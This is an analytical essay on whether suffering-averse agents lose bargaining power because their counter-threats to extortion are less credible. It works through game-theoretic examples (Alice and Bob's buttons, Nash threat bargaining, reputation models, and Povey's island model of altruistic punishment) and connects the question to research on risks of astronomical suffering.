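# Suffering-averse agents and the credibility of counter-threats

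## Threats, counter-threats and credibility

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more from it than they would gain. Often one party announces that it will respond to a harmful act with harm of its own, and the other party holds back if it believes this. A suffering-averse agent, which treats the suffering it would cause as a serious reason not to act or refuses to cause any at all, can make the same announcement, but others who know its values have reason to doubt that it would follow through. A deterrence asymmetry exists when one side can credibly threaten to cause suffering and the other cannot, and the scrupulous side may have to give way repeatedly to people with fewer scruples. Working out how much bargaining power it loses takes both game theory and moral philosophy.

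A threat is a conditional announcement made by one party, the threatener, to another party from which it wants something, the target. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on commitment, defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if the target acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the target complies. Either can be used to stop the target from doing something (deterrence) or to make it do something (compellence). A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely without anyone acting, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can stall until the demand no longer matters.

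Extortion is a form of compellence: threatening to make someone worse off than if the threatener had left them alone, in order to gain a concession. The target may reply with a counter-threat, announcing that it will retaliate if the threatener makes the threat or carries it out. Retaliation is the harmful act the target announces. Tobias Baumann, a researcher on large-scale future suffering, points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that a target can adopt a policy of punishing the threat itself, even when the threatener does not follow through, to discourage others from trying.

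### Extortion, trade and punishment

Extortion is hard to tell from trade by form alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two proposals. A robber will harm a passer-by if she keeps her valuables but not if she hands them over. A salesman will provide a holiday if the customer pays but not otherwise. Both make what they will do depend on what the other person does, so distinguishing the proposals requires a baseline that represents how things stand without them. The passer-by normally keeps her valuables and comes to no harm, so refusing the robber leaves her worse off than normal, while refusing the salesman leaves the customer where she was.

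Problems arise when it is unclear what "normal" means. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay on coercion opened the modern debate, imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick chose between the two baselines according to the slave's own preference; later writers, especially Alan Wertheimer, used the moral baseline throughout. The definition of extortion given above uses a simpler baseline, which is what the target would have if the threatener left it alone. It correctly classifies the slave owner's proposal as a threat, since an owner who left the slave alone would not beat him.

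Baumann uses a similar idea, the "default option", which he admits is vague. It could mean whatever an agent would have done if it had simply maximised its own utility. Positive-sum trade makes both parties better off than the default. An extorter threatens to make the target worse off than the default unless it hands over resources, and carrying out the threat usually leaves the extorter worse off too, or at least no better off. An agent that retaliates also hurts both sides, but only in response to an uncooperative or harmful act by the other.

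This classification groups legitimate punishment with retaliation. In *Coercion*, Maximilian Kiener contrasts a robber's "give me the money or I will shoot" with a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot". Both threaten to make someone much worse off than if the speaker had walked away, and philosophers disagree about whether the officer's legitimate threat counts as coercion. The relevant difference here is that the officer's threat responds to a danger the gunman has already created.

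Baumann thinks people condemn extortion and accept retaliation for mostly practical reasons. Extortion is bad for most agents, so they have reason to condemn it in general. The possibility of retaliation can keep people cooperating, as it does in repeated games where each player copies the other's last move, and most agents gain from that. One of his own examples, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency, fits his definitions badly. A pure egoist would walk past by default, so the law threatens to make him worse off than his default. This is technically extortion, yet the average person has good reason to support the law. Calling a threat "extortion" or "retaliation" therefore describes its structure, and judging it morally requires a separate argument. A suffering-averse agent could think a given retaliation legitimate and still be unwilling to inflict it.

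### Why a failed threat is hard to carry out

A threat is credible if others have good reason to believe that the threatener would carry it out. Nozick made credibility to the target one of his conditions for coercion, and strategists have treated it as the central difficulty. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter from his work on military strategy, Schelling describes the problem as keeping a threat of war from sounding like a bluff. The difficulty arises because, as Slantchev observes, a threat burdens its maker if it fails, whereas a promise does so if it succeeds. The threatener need do nothing if the target complies, but if the target refuses, the threatener has to decide whether to take on the burden of an act that can no longer bring the concession.

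Baumann has a small example that makes this concrete. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values money in direct proportion to the amount. By pressing a button, Alice can wipe out Bob's entire fortune, though doing so costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. If making the threat costs nothing, and Alice leaves the button alone once Bob has paid, there are four possible outcomes:

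| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting at the last decision and reasoning towards the first. The last decision is Alice's, after Bob has refused. Pressing the button leaves her with $9,500 and not pressing it leaves her with $10,000, so she does not press. Bob can work this out, so he refuses. Alice can work out that he will refuse, so she has nothing to gain by threatening. The threat would not be credible however much harm the button did, as long as pressing it cost Alice anything.

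This conclusion is fragile because it holds only if Bob is nearly certain that Alice would not press. If Bob thinks she would press with probability *p*, refusing leaves him with $10,000 × (1 − *p*) on average, while paying leaves him with $9,000, so he should pay if *p* exceeds one in ten. If he were sure she would press, he would do better to pay any sum short of his whole fortune. A severe threat can therefore work even if it is only slightly credible. The same is true of counter-threats, which should help a target with scruples. However, the more severe the threat, the harder it is to believe that such an agent would carry it out.

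The payoffs favour Alice. Baumann suggests that extortion works well only if the threatener can gain much relative to what she can lose, the target can gain little by refusing relative to what it can lose, and the threat hurts the target far more than the threatener. Alice stands to gain $1,000 and to lose $500. Compared with paying, refusing saves Bob $1,000 at best and costs him a further $9,000 at worst. The button does twenty times as much damage to him as to her. If Alice could bind herself to press it after a refusal, the threat would be worth making whenever the chance of Bob's paying exceeded one third, but Bob has no reason to believe she would press it.

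Baumann stresses that giving in invites further extortion, so paying may cost Bob much more than the sum demanded, which gives him more reason to refuse. If paying $1,000 now would lead to another $3,000 of demands later, and refusing would lead to none, Bob should refuse as long as *p* is below 40 per cent.

There are three usual ways to make a threat believable. An agent that expects more conflicts can build a reputation by carrying out a threat at a loss, so that others will believe the next one. Anger or a desire for revenge can make an agent want to carry out the threat even when it gains nothing else by doing so. An agent can also use a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes carrying out the threat automatic or penalizes backing out.

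Targets need these sources of credibility as much as threateners do. A target that has lost its money does not get it back by hurting whoever destroyed it, so backward induction undermines counter-threats too, even those of an agent with no scruples. In practice, people seem to find threats of retaliation more believable than extortion. Baumann thinks retaliation is psychologically easier to commit to, and Schelling makes a related point about defending a homeland: when Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had spent the night recalculating whether this was the right policy. A suffering-averse agent may not get this benefit of the doubt, because it gains nothing by retaliating, like any other target, and also wants to avoid the suffering that retaliation would cause.

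Backward induction also assumes that an agent does whatever is best for it at each moment, which not every theory of rational choice requires. Baumann considers the extreme case of two agents that can read and simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse to give in, and the threatener, foreseeing this, would make no threat. It is equally plausible that the threatener would verifiably commit to following through, and the target, foreseeing this, would give in. Baumann finds no obvious solution, and it is unclear whether better prediction helps threateners or targets.

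### Three forms of suffering aversion

How much an aversion to suffering weakens a counter-threat depends on the form the aversion takes. The mildest form is a finite weight on suffering. Let *c* be the material cost of retaliating, *S* the suffering it would cause, and *w* the price the agent puts on each unit of suffering. Retaliation then costs *c* + *wS*, and the agent will retaliate if the benefit, chiefly fewer future threats, is larger. Suppose the material cost is $500, the suffering comes to 10 units and the benefit is worth $3,000. The agent retaliates if *w* is $200, because the total cost is $2,500, but not if *w* is $300, because the total is then $3,500. Anyone who knows *w* can make the same calculation, so this agent's counter-threats are credible only in some conflicts.

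A rule against causing suffering is different, because no benefit is large enough to override it. An agent with such a rule can still threaten to retaliate, but this would be a bluff, and it would work only while others are unsure about the rule. Bluffing can work, since a one-in-ten suspicion was enough to change Bob's choice in the Alice and Bob game. However, the agent would have to keep its values at least partly hidden, which is hard to reconcile with a public commitment to them.

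The strictest form forbids even making the threat. Many people share the intuition that a threat can be wrong even if it never leads to harm. *On the moral objection to coercion* (White, 2015) describes a case in which Green threatens to beat Brown up if Brown goes to Malibu. Brown stays away, so Green never beats anybody up, but most people still think she has done something wrong unless she has some special justification. The UN Charter similarly forbids states from threatening force as well as using it, although Reichberg and Syse note in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* that a threat does no direct and tangible harm by itself and can make room for negotiation.

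The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Mitchell Berman, who follows Vinit Haksar, the principle that a coercive threat is immoral if the threatened act would be immoral to carry out. An agent that accepts this principle and thinks it is always wrong to cause suffering must also rule out threatening to cause it, even as a bluff. If the agent rejects the principle, it can still bluff.

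### Where the question comes from

Concern about threats developed in research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a very large scale. Baumann counts agents that threaten to harm others as one source of s-risks, because carrying out the threats could do enormous damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, published Baumann's proposal for surrogate goals in 2018. A surrogate goal is a harmless goal that an agent adopts so that threats target it instead of what the agent really cares about. In 2019 the Center published Jesse Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving transformative AI.

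Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill link moral scruples to losing to extortion in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay Forethought published in August 2025. They ask whether a society with advanced AI could reach a nearly best outcome if only a minority held the correct moral view and wanted to act on it. Their main hope is trade, in which groups that value different things each give up what they care little about. Threats could undermine this. For example, someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them to extract resources from someone who cares. Moorhouse and MacAskill add in a footnote that, for the same resources, threatening to cause a specific harm generally gives more leverage than threatening to destroy or withhold a compensating amount of good. If so, an agent that is strongly averse to suffering is a more attractive target, whether or not it can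 retaliate.

The same notes show how much the damage from threats depends on the weight given to harms relative to goods. Suppose executed threats consume 1 per cent of all resources. If harms and goods count equally, the value of the future falls by 2 percentage points, 1 for the resources diverted and 1 for the harm done. If harms count a hundred times as much, the 1 per cent of harm outweighs the 99 per cent of good, and the future as a whole has negative value.

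Those figures concern threats that somebody carries out. But Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people who hold the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten other groups, and so could lose most of their resources through extortion even if nobody ever executes a threat. They think it's not obvious that law would solve the problem, since a legal system that reliably prevented such threats might not be both stable and acceptable to all sides. They make the point about resources in one sentence, without a model, and acknowledge that they "have not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". They say public writing on threats is scarce, partly because people worry that spreading knowledge of the subject makes threats more likely.

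That sentence also overlooks the important difference between making threats and making counter-threats. A group that never extorts others gives up whatever extortion would have earned it, but that doesn't make it easy to extort, because it might still retaliate ferociously against anyone who threatened it. The step from "less likely to threaten" to "could lose most of their resources" holds only if the group is also reluctant to make counter-threats and nothing else protects it.

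## The argument, premise by premise

The argument that scruples cost bargaining power has four premises and two conclusions:

1. To deter a threatener, a target needs a credible counter-threat.
2. The counter-threats that would be effective cause suffering.
3. A suffering-averse agent would not carry out a counter-threat that causes suffering.
4. Others know this.
5. So the suffering-averse agent cannot deter others from threatening it.
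6. So it bargains from a weaker position than an agent with the same resources and no such scruples.

The first conclusion follows from the premises. The second also requires that people who are free to threaten the agent want to do so, and that their threats change the terms on which it settles. Determining how large that effect is requires a model of bargaining.

### What a counter-threat changes

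In the Alice and Bob game, Alice could destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and Bob could not retaliate. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann then gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs Bob $1,000. If Bob is certain to press it when Alice presses hers, the game is equivalent to one in which only Alice has a button. Pressing it then costs her $2,500 instead of $500, and costs Bob $11,000 instead of $10,000 (Baumann lets Bob's money go below zero).

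A companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, expresses Baumann's three conditions for successful extortion as ratios. For a demand of $1,000, the ratios are as follows.

| Ratio | Bob has no button | Bob is certain to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice can gain, divided by what she can lose | 2 | 0.4 |
| What Bob saves by refusing if Alice backs down, divided by what refusing costs him if she doesn't | 0.11 | 0.10 |
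| Harm to Bob, divided by cost to Alice | 20 | 4.4 |

Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the first ratio is above 1, the second below 1 and the third above 1. Here the first condition fails. The third ratio, harm to cost, drops a long way but stays well above 1, and the second moves slightly in Alice's favour because Bob now has more to lose if she presses. If Alice had bound herself to press after a refusal, threatening would be worthwhile for her only if the chance of Bob giving in was above five in seven, compared with one in three without Bob's button.

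These thresholds are rules of thumb, and Baumann leaves open how credibility fits into them. A simple way to include it is to multiply the $2,000 by the probability Alice assigns to Bob retaliating. If that probability is one in four, she expects pressing to cost her $1,000 in all, which is what she hopes to gain. A button that destroyed $10,000 would have the same effect at a probability of one in twenty.

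Bob could go further and punish the threat itself. Alice would then lose $2,000 for making the threat, and would end up $1,000 down even if Bob paid. But this policy would be harder for Bob to follow, because he would be hurting someone who had not yet hurt him.

This doesn't show that deterrence needs a counter-threat. Alice's own $500 cost gives her a reason not to press, and if Bob never gave in, she would gain nothing by threatening him. Other people might also punish her on Bob's behalf. Baumann suggests that retaliation, including prosecution by the state, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. If so, a target without a credible counter-threat lacks an important means of deterrence, though perhaps not the only one. The first premise is defensible in that weaker form, but it then supports only weaker conclusions.

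### Whether effective retaliation causes suffering

In the calculation above, Alice holds back because she would lose money. Any other loss that mattered to her as much would also deter her, whether or not it involved suffering. The second premise is therefore a claim about which punishments happen to be available, and it is false wherever a painless punishment is severe enough to deter.

This premise is most plausible when the stakes are high. In Baumann's Cold War example, one nuclear power could not sensibly demand money from another by threatening to bomb it. The threatened harm would be enormous and paying would be cheap by comparison, so two of the three ratios favour the threatener. But the demand fails on the third, because the other side can bomb back. Such retaliation would kill and injure vast numbers of people, most of whom had no part in making the threat.

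A mild penalty may be enough against petty extortion, but Bob needs harsher or more certain retaliation against larger demands. For Alice's possible loss to match her possible gain, the expected retaliation must cost her at least the demand minus the $500 she already pays. That is $500 if she demands $1,000 and $4,500 if she demands $5,000.

### The gap between threatening and acting

Pressing the button costs Bob $1,000, so he will retaliate only if the future benefit exceeds $1,000 + *wS*, where *wS* is again the dollar value he places on avoiding the suffering. A single encounter offers no future benefit, so Bob would not retaliate even if he were indifferent to suffering, just as Alice would not press her own button. Both have this credibility gap, but Bob's is wider because he is averse to suffering.

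To see when the extra width matters, suppose that Alice and Bob would each gain the same amount in reputation by following through. Suppose also that a suffering-averse Bob prices the suffering at $1,200 in total, so he retaliates only for a benefit above $2,200. Alice knows all this and works out whether pressing would benefit her.

| Reputational gain from following through | Would Alice press against an indifferent Bob? | Would she press against an averse Bob? |
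|---|---|---|
| $300 | No, pressing costs more than it gains | No, for the same reason |
| $800 | Yes, he would not retaliate | Yes, he would not retaliate |
| $2,000 | No, he would retaliate | Yes, he would not retaliate |
| $2,300 | No, he would retaliate | No, he would retaliate |
| $3,000 | Yes, in spite of retaliation | Yes, in spite of retaliation |

Scruples change the outcome only when the gain is between $1,000 and $2,200. Neither version of Bob retaliates below that range, and both retaliate above it. At $800, Bob is at a disadvantage because Alice's button is cheaper to press than his, not because of his values.

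Non-monetary motives can make a threat more or less credible. In the textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) uses the example of nuisance suits, meritless lawsuits brought in the hope of a settlement. A plaintiff can make the threat of going to trial more credible by paying some of the costs early, or by having a non-monetary motive such as a taste for revenge. Bob's aversion to suffering is also a non-monetary motive, but it makes his threat less credible. Paying early would only partly help him. If he had already spent the $1,000, a Bob indifferent to suffering would retaliate for any benefit, while the averse Bob would still need a benefit of more than $1,200.

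So far Bob has counted only the suffering he himself would cause. An agent that minds suffering whoever causes it must also count the suffering its retaliation would prevent, and this can reverse the result. Suppose Bob counts each unit of suffering as a $100 loss. Retaliating would cost him $1,000 and cause 12 units of suffering, but it would also bring $800 in material benefits and discourage later threats whose execution would have caused 20 units. Retaliating is then worth $2,800 to him and costs $2,200, so he does it. If he were indifferent to suffering, he would count only the $800 and the $1,000, and would not retaliate. The third premise therefore always holds for an agent with an absolute rule, but not always for one that weighs suffering. An agent that weighs all suffering equally may be more willing to retaliate than an indifferent one.

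### What others know about the agent

Real threateners have to guess what the other side wants, although models of bargaining often assume that each side knows, as John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) does. Suppose that retaliating would bring Bob $2,000 in future benefits, so that he retaliates if he values avoiding the suffering at less than $1,000. If Alice thinks this value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $4,000, she puts the chance of retaliation at one in four. By the earlier calculation, that is just enough to make her expected loss equal her expected gain. Bob will probably do nothing, but his counter-threat still has some force because Alice cannot be sure.

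Uncertainty also protects the target because a threatener who does not know what the target cares about will have trouble finding the threat that hurts most. Baumann lists hiding or misrepresenting one's values as a defence against extortion. He writes that this lowers the second of his ratios, but by his own definition a less painful threat raises it, which is what the target wants. An agent that conceals its aversion to suffering therefore seems readier to retaliate and harder to hurt.

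Others can also wrongly believe that the agent would not retaliate, and this mistake harms the agent. Schelling points out that announcing an intention does not make it true, and that a true one may still not be believed. An agent with a reputation for gentleness might have a good reason to retaliate and still fail to convince anyone that it would. How the agent comes across matters too. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him $10, and who is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. The argument's fourth premise should therefore be that others *believe* the agent would not retaliate, whether or not they are right.

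### What the loss costs in a bargain

Extortion has the same basic payoffs as bargaining over a trade. As Baumann notes, the two sides are in effect negotiating what the threatener will get for not carrying out the threat, and both prefer a deal to the worst outcome. One can therefore use bargaining theory to estimate what a counter-threat is worth.

The standard tool is the model in Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extends his earlier theory to situations with threats. First, each side chooses what it will do if the two fail to agree. These choices fix the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. The two sides then settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over that point. Each side chooses its threat to get a better settlement, and in the model they always reach one, so nobody carries out a threat.

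Take a constructed example in which A and B have 100 units to divide and both value units in direct proportion to their number. Whatever they agree, their combined gain over the disagreement point is the same, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So the parties split the gain evenly, which gives:

A's share = ½ × (100 + A's disagreement payoff − B's disagreement payoff)

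B's share follows the same formula with the two payoffs swapped. If neither can hurt the other, both disagreement payoffs are 0 and each side gets 50.

Now suppose A can impose a loss of 45 on B by taking a loss of 5 itself. The disagreement payoffs become −5 for A and −45 for B, so A gets ½ × (100 − 5 + 45) = 70 and B gets 30. If B can do the same to A, both disagreement payoffs fall to −50 and the split returns to 50/50. In general, a threat raises its maker's share by half the difference between the loss it would impose on the other side and the loss its maker would take. For A that is half of 40, or 20 units. If the two losses are equal, the threat gains its maker nothing. Baumann puts the threshold for his harm-to-cost ratio at the same point.

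Suppose next that B's retaliation would cause one unit of suffering, which lowers B's utility by *w*. If bargaining fails and both sides act, A still ends up at −50, but B ends up at −50 − *w*. B's share becomes 50 − *w*/2, which is 40 at *w* = 20 and 30 at *w* = 40. B would also get 30 with no counter-threat, so at *w* = 40 the counter-threat gains it nothing, even though in this model B is certain to retaliate. If *w* is above 40, threatening to retaliate leaves B with less than 30, so it does better to make no threat and accept 30.

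### Credibility, leverage and being easy to hurt

B's counter-threat can be certain and still useless, because B dreads its own retaliation. If talks break down, B has to live with the suffering it has caused, so it will concede a good deal to prevent that, and A can exploit this. The original argument was about credibility, meaning whether A believes that B would retaliate. An aversion to suffering can reduce both credibility and leverage, which is how far B's retaliation, once A believes in it, moves the bargain in B's favour.

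The example can include each of them. Suppose A thinks B would retaliate with probability *p* if the talks failed, and that A is right. B's share is then 30 + *p*(40 − *w*)/2.

| Price B puts on the suffering | A is sure B would not retaliate | A thinks it an even chance | A is sure B would |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| *w* = 20 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| *w* = 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

B gets 40 either if it doesn't mind the suffering but A only half believes it will retaliate, or if it minds moderately and A has no doubts. These cases need different remedies. An arrangement that forced B to retaliate would raise the first B's share from 40 to 50, but it would do nothing for the second, which is already certain to retaliate, or for any B whose *w* is 40. Such a B would need a form of retaliation that troubled it less.

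An agent can also do badly in a bargain because it is easy to hurt, even if it retaliates freely. Suppose A's threat would make third parties suffer, and B minds this as much as losing another 40 units. B's disagreement payoff drops to −85 if it does not retaliate, and its share falls from 30 to 10. Being able to retaliate without qualms would still be worth 20 units to B, as before, but would only bring its share back to 30. An agent that objects only to causing suffering itself avoids this problem, since it does not mind suffering that A causes. An agent that cares about all suffering does not avoid it, and this is the same agent that might have had an extra reason to retaliate, to prevent future harm.

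### When both sides are averse

So far the argument has assumed that A doesn't mind causing suffering. If it does, its threat loses leverage for the same reason as B's. Suppose each side's action would cause one unit of suffering, which A counts as a loss of 20 and B as a loss of 40. A's threat then raises its share by 10 units instead of 20, B's threat has no effect, and the split is 60/40. If the two are equally averse, they divide the 100 units equally, however strong the aversion is. In this model, B's aversion therefore puts it at a disadvantage only to the extent that B is more averse than A.

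If both count the suffering as a loss of 40 or more, neither gains by threatening. They get 50 each, as two ruthless parties would, but if the talks break down, both end up at 0 instead of −50. That matters outside the model, where talks sometimes fail. Baumann warns that strong counter-threats can escalate a conflict, and that others may be unable to tell preparations for retaliation from preparations for extortion.

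Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative Strategic Games* extends the approach to any number of players. Their measure of what a player's position is worth includes the player's ability to inflict losses on others and what "spoilers" lose by doing so. They derive it from axioms, one of which is that everyone gets the same amount if no group of players has an effective threat. Two averse parties in effect have no effective threat against each other, but each must know about the other's scruples. If B wrongly took A to be ruthless, it might settle for 30 to avoid something A would never have done.

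### Whether Nash's model is the right one

Rival formulas agree on the 100-unit example. Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, show that all the major solutions to two-person games with threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, coincide if payoffs are transferable and each side has complete information. "Transferable" means that one side can pass value to the other unit for unit, as it can with money. B's aversion fits this assumption if B treats a given amount of suffering as equivalent to losing some number of units. An absolute rule allows no such equivalence, but the result is still easy to work out, since B never threatens and gets 30.

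Nash's model assumes that if negotiation fails, the parties carry out their threats, however much they lose by doing so. This assumption is much more open to question. The Alice and Bob game, in which the two have $20,000 between them, shows how much depends on it. If only Alice has a button, the disagreement point is $9,500 for her and nothing for Bob, and the formula gives her $14,750. Bob pays her $4,750, even though backward induction implies that she would never have pressed the button. If Bob also has a button and no qualms about using it, the payment falls to $4,250. By Baumann's rule of thumb, this counter-threat was enough to spoil the extortion, but in Nash's model it is worth only $500 to Bob, and nothing if he values avoiding the suffering at $1,000 or more.

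Bob also does much worse here than if the two had never bargained. If neither presses their button, each ends up with $10,000. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own choice. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that bargaining from Nash's threat point can leave a player worse off than an equilibrium without any agreement. If neither pressing their button were the disagreement point instead, Bob would pay nothing, so his scruples would cost him nothing. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) modeled the game as a series of alternating offers, including a version without commitment. They could recover the standard results only by adding assumptions, and they concluded that the usual analysis makes these assumptions without stating them.

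Nash's model is therefore good for measuring leverage when threats are credible, but not for establishing that they are. Its prediction that an averse B gets 30 depends on A having some way to carry out its threat. If A has none, the split returns to 50/50.

In other accounts of bargaining, the loss depends on different things. In Rasmusen (2020), *Back to Bargaining Basics*, each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk that the talks break down. Two similar players split the surplus equally, but if one is more risk-averse, that player gets less. An agent horrified by what might follow a breakdown could well behave like the more risk-averse player, though the model is not about suffering.

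Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considers factions with different values that could fight for complete control or agree to share it. He thinks each side's share should reflect its chance of winning the fight, which depends roughly on its resources and its potential for growth. By that standard, a group that wants to reduce suffering is no worse off than an equally powerful rival, unless its scruples make it more likely to lose. If refusing to use harmful methods cut its chance of winning from 50 to 30 per cent, the group would lose as much as B does in the 100-unit example.

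The best support for Nash's answer comes from Abreu and Pearce (2007), *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*. In their model, the two sides can hurt each other while they negotiate and can sign a binding contract at any time. Each side has a small chance of being a committed type, which follows a fixed plan whether or not doing so benefits it. Ordinary players imitate committed ones, and each waits for the other to give in. As the chance of real commitment shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the one Nash predicted. No outside party has to enforce the threats. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce say that enforcement is much less of a problem in this setting than in Nash's original one.

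The reason is how quickly each side builds a reputation for being committed. If waiting is painful for B, B will hold out only if A seems likely to give in soon. In equilibrium, if A is only pretending to be committed, it must give in at a rate just high enough to keep B indifferent between waiting and conceding. The faster a pretender would give in, the more strongly A's holding out suggests real commitment. The side with the higher rate of giving in therefore builds its reputation faster, and if each side's initial chance of being committed is tiny, the other side almost always gives in at the start.

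Abreu and Pearce give a formula for these rates. A's rate is proportional to what B loses by waiting instead of accepting A's offer, divided by what B would gain if A gave in. We can apply it to the constructed example by treating the 100 units as a yearly flow, with A insisting on 70 and B on 50.

| While they wait | A's rate | B's rate | Who gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A hurts the other side | 75/20 = 3.75 | 55/20 = 2.75 | B |
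| Both do, and B doesn't mind the suffering | 80/20 = 4 | 100/20 = 5 | A |
| Both do, and B puts a price of 40 on the suffering | 120/20 = 6 | 100/20 = 5 | B |

In the last row, B retaliates throughout but still loses, because waiting has become worse for B than for A. B loses leverage here too, although this model does not assume that the threats are binding.

The fourth premise, that others know about the agent's scruples, affects whether the theorem applies. The theorem requires that neither side be vastly more likely than the other to be committed, and that each have some chance of being the type that carries out Nash's recommended threat until it gets its way. If A is ruthless, it easily meets the second requirement. But if B has convinced everyone that it would never cause suffering, others will see no chance that B is that type, and the theorem no longer guarantees B the 50 units that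 retaliation might otherwise have secured.

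## Models and experiments on reluctant punishers

In the 100-unit example, B was reluctant to retaliate because it gave weight to suffering, and that weight could take any value. Economists have modeled a similar reluctance that comes from altruism. An altruist counts other people's gains and losses as partly its own, so it loses something when it hurts someone who has behaved badly. The models show how this affects cooperation in a whole group. Experiments add evidence on how often people carry out threats that cost them money and what they gain by making those threats.

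### Altruists who won't punish

In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) criticised the view that altruism makes families and other groups work better. They argued that altruists are often open to exploitation and have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals. Others may see an altruist as a "softy" and ignore its threats.

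In part of their argument, people who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate out of self-interest if each knows that cheating will end the cooperation. Once it ends, both do whatever suits them best in a single encounter. Altruism makes that outcome better, because people who care about each other don't behave very badly even after cooperation ends. Losing the cooperation is then a milder punishment and discourages cheating less.

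Mild altruism can make cooperation harder to sustain, as a constructed example shows. Suppose each partner gets 10 a round from cooperating, while cheating brings 14 once and leaves each with 4 a round afterwards. Cheating then gains 4 now and loses 6 in every later round. If each round counts *δ* times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*), so cooperation holds as long as *δ* is at least 0.4. Now suppose mild altruism lowers the gain from cheating from 4 to 3, but raises what each partner gets in later rounds from 4 to 9. Cheating then loses only 1 in each later round, and cooperation needs a *δ* of at least 0.75. Partners with a *δ* of 0.6 could therefore cooperate if they were selfish, but not if they were mildly altruistic, though the altruistic partners would still get 9 a round instead of 10.

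Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, raise a related problem about free riders, people who enjoy what a group provides without contributing. Groups can keep free riders in check if some members are willing to pay to punish them. Unconditional altruism weakens the motive to punish because it includes concern for free riders. For example, a member who gets $4 worth of satisfaction from punishing a free rider might pay $2 to make him lose $6. If she also counts half of his loss as her own, punishing him costs her $5 in total, so she leaves him alone. Altruism only toward contributors would not have this effect.

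### Povey's island

Bernheim and Stark thought that the harm done by soft punishers had to be worked out case by case. Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, looked for a general answer with a simple game. People sit in their gardens on an island, drinking beer. One by one they finish, and each either walks to the bin or throws the bottle into someone else's garden. A bottle lowers the garden owner's payoff by 1. Walking to the bin lowers the walker's payoff by between 0 and 1, depending on the distance, which everyone can see. Throwing a bottle therefore harms the owner more than it benefits the thrower, so the best outcome is that nobody throws one.

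Each islander gives other people's gains and losses *θ* times the weight of their own. *θ* is the same for everyone and ranges from 0 (pure selfishness) to 1 (complete impartiality).

Suppose first that throwing a bottle has no consequences for the thrower. An islander who throws it avoids the walk, but minds the neighbour's loss as much as losing *θ* himself. He throws only if he minds the walk more than losing *θ*. More altruistic people are therefore less tempted to do harm, which Povey calls the temptation effect. If this were the only effect, more altruism would always be better.

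Now suppose the islanders agree that if anyone throws a bottle, everyone who later finishes a beer will throw their empty bottle into the offender's garden. The offender gains at most 1 − *θ*, when the bin is as far away as possible. Whether the punishment outweighs this gain depends on how often the neighbours carry it out and how much it hurts.

A neighbour whose own walk would cost less than *θ* would rather walk than hit the offender. The islanders overcome this reluctance by making anyone who refuses the new target. Somebody will be hit in either case, so taking the offender's place costs the refuser 1 − *θ* for each bottle. This is enough to make neighbours throw some bottles they would rather not, but not necessarily all of them. If all distances to the bin are equally likely, neighbours refuse when the walk costs less than *T*, where

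*θ* − *T* = [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] × (1 − *θ*) × (1 − *T*)

The left side is what a neighbour gains by refusing when the walk costs exactly *T*, and the right side is what he loses by being the target from then on. If *θ* is at most *δ*, neighbours punish on every turn and *T* is 0. The willingness effect is the rise in *T* as *θ* increases above *δ*.

Altruism also makes the punishment milder, which Povey calls the severity effect. A bottle leaves the offender worse off by 1, but an altruistic offender is partly consoled because the thrower has avoided a walk. Povey compares this to a fine that the authorities spend on other people, which an altruist minds less than a selfish person does.

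The following figures apply Povey's conditions to islanders with a *δ* of 0.45. At that *δ*, a loss of 1 on every future turn is equivalent to a loss of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, today.

| Altruism (*θ*) | Share of turns on which neighbours punish | Cost of the punishment to the offender | Greatest temptation to throw | Does the island stay clean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.82 | 1.00 | No |
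| 0.2 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.80 | No |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.65 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 59% | 0.28 | 0.40 | No |
| 0.8 | 24% | 0.06 | 0.20 | No |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | Yes |

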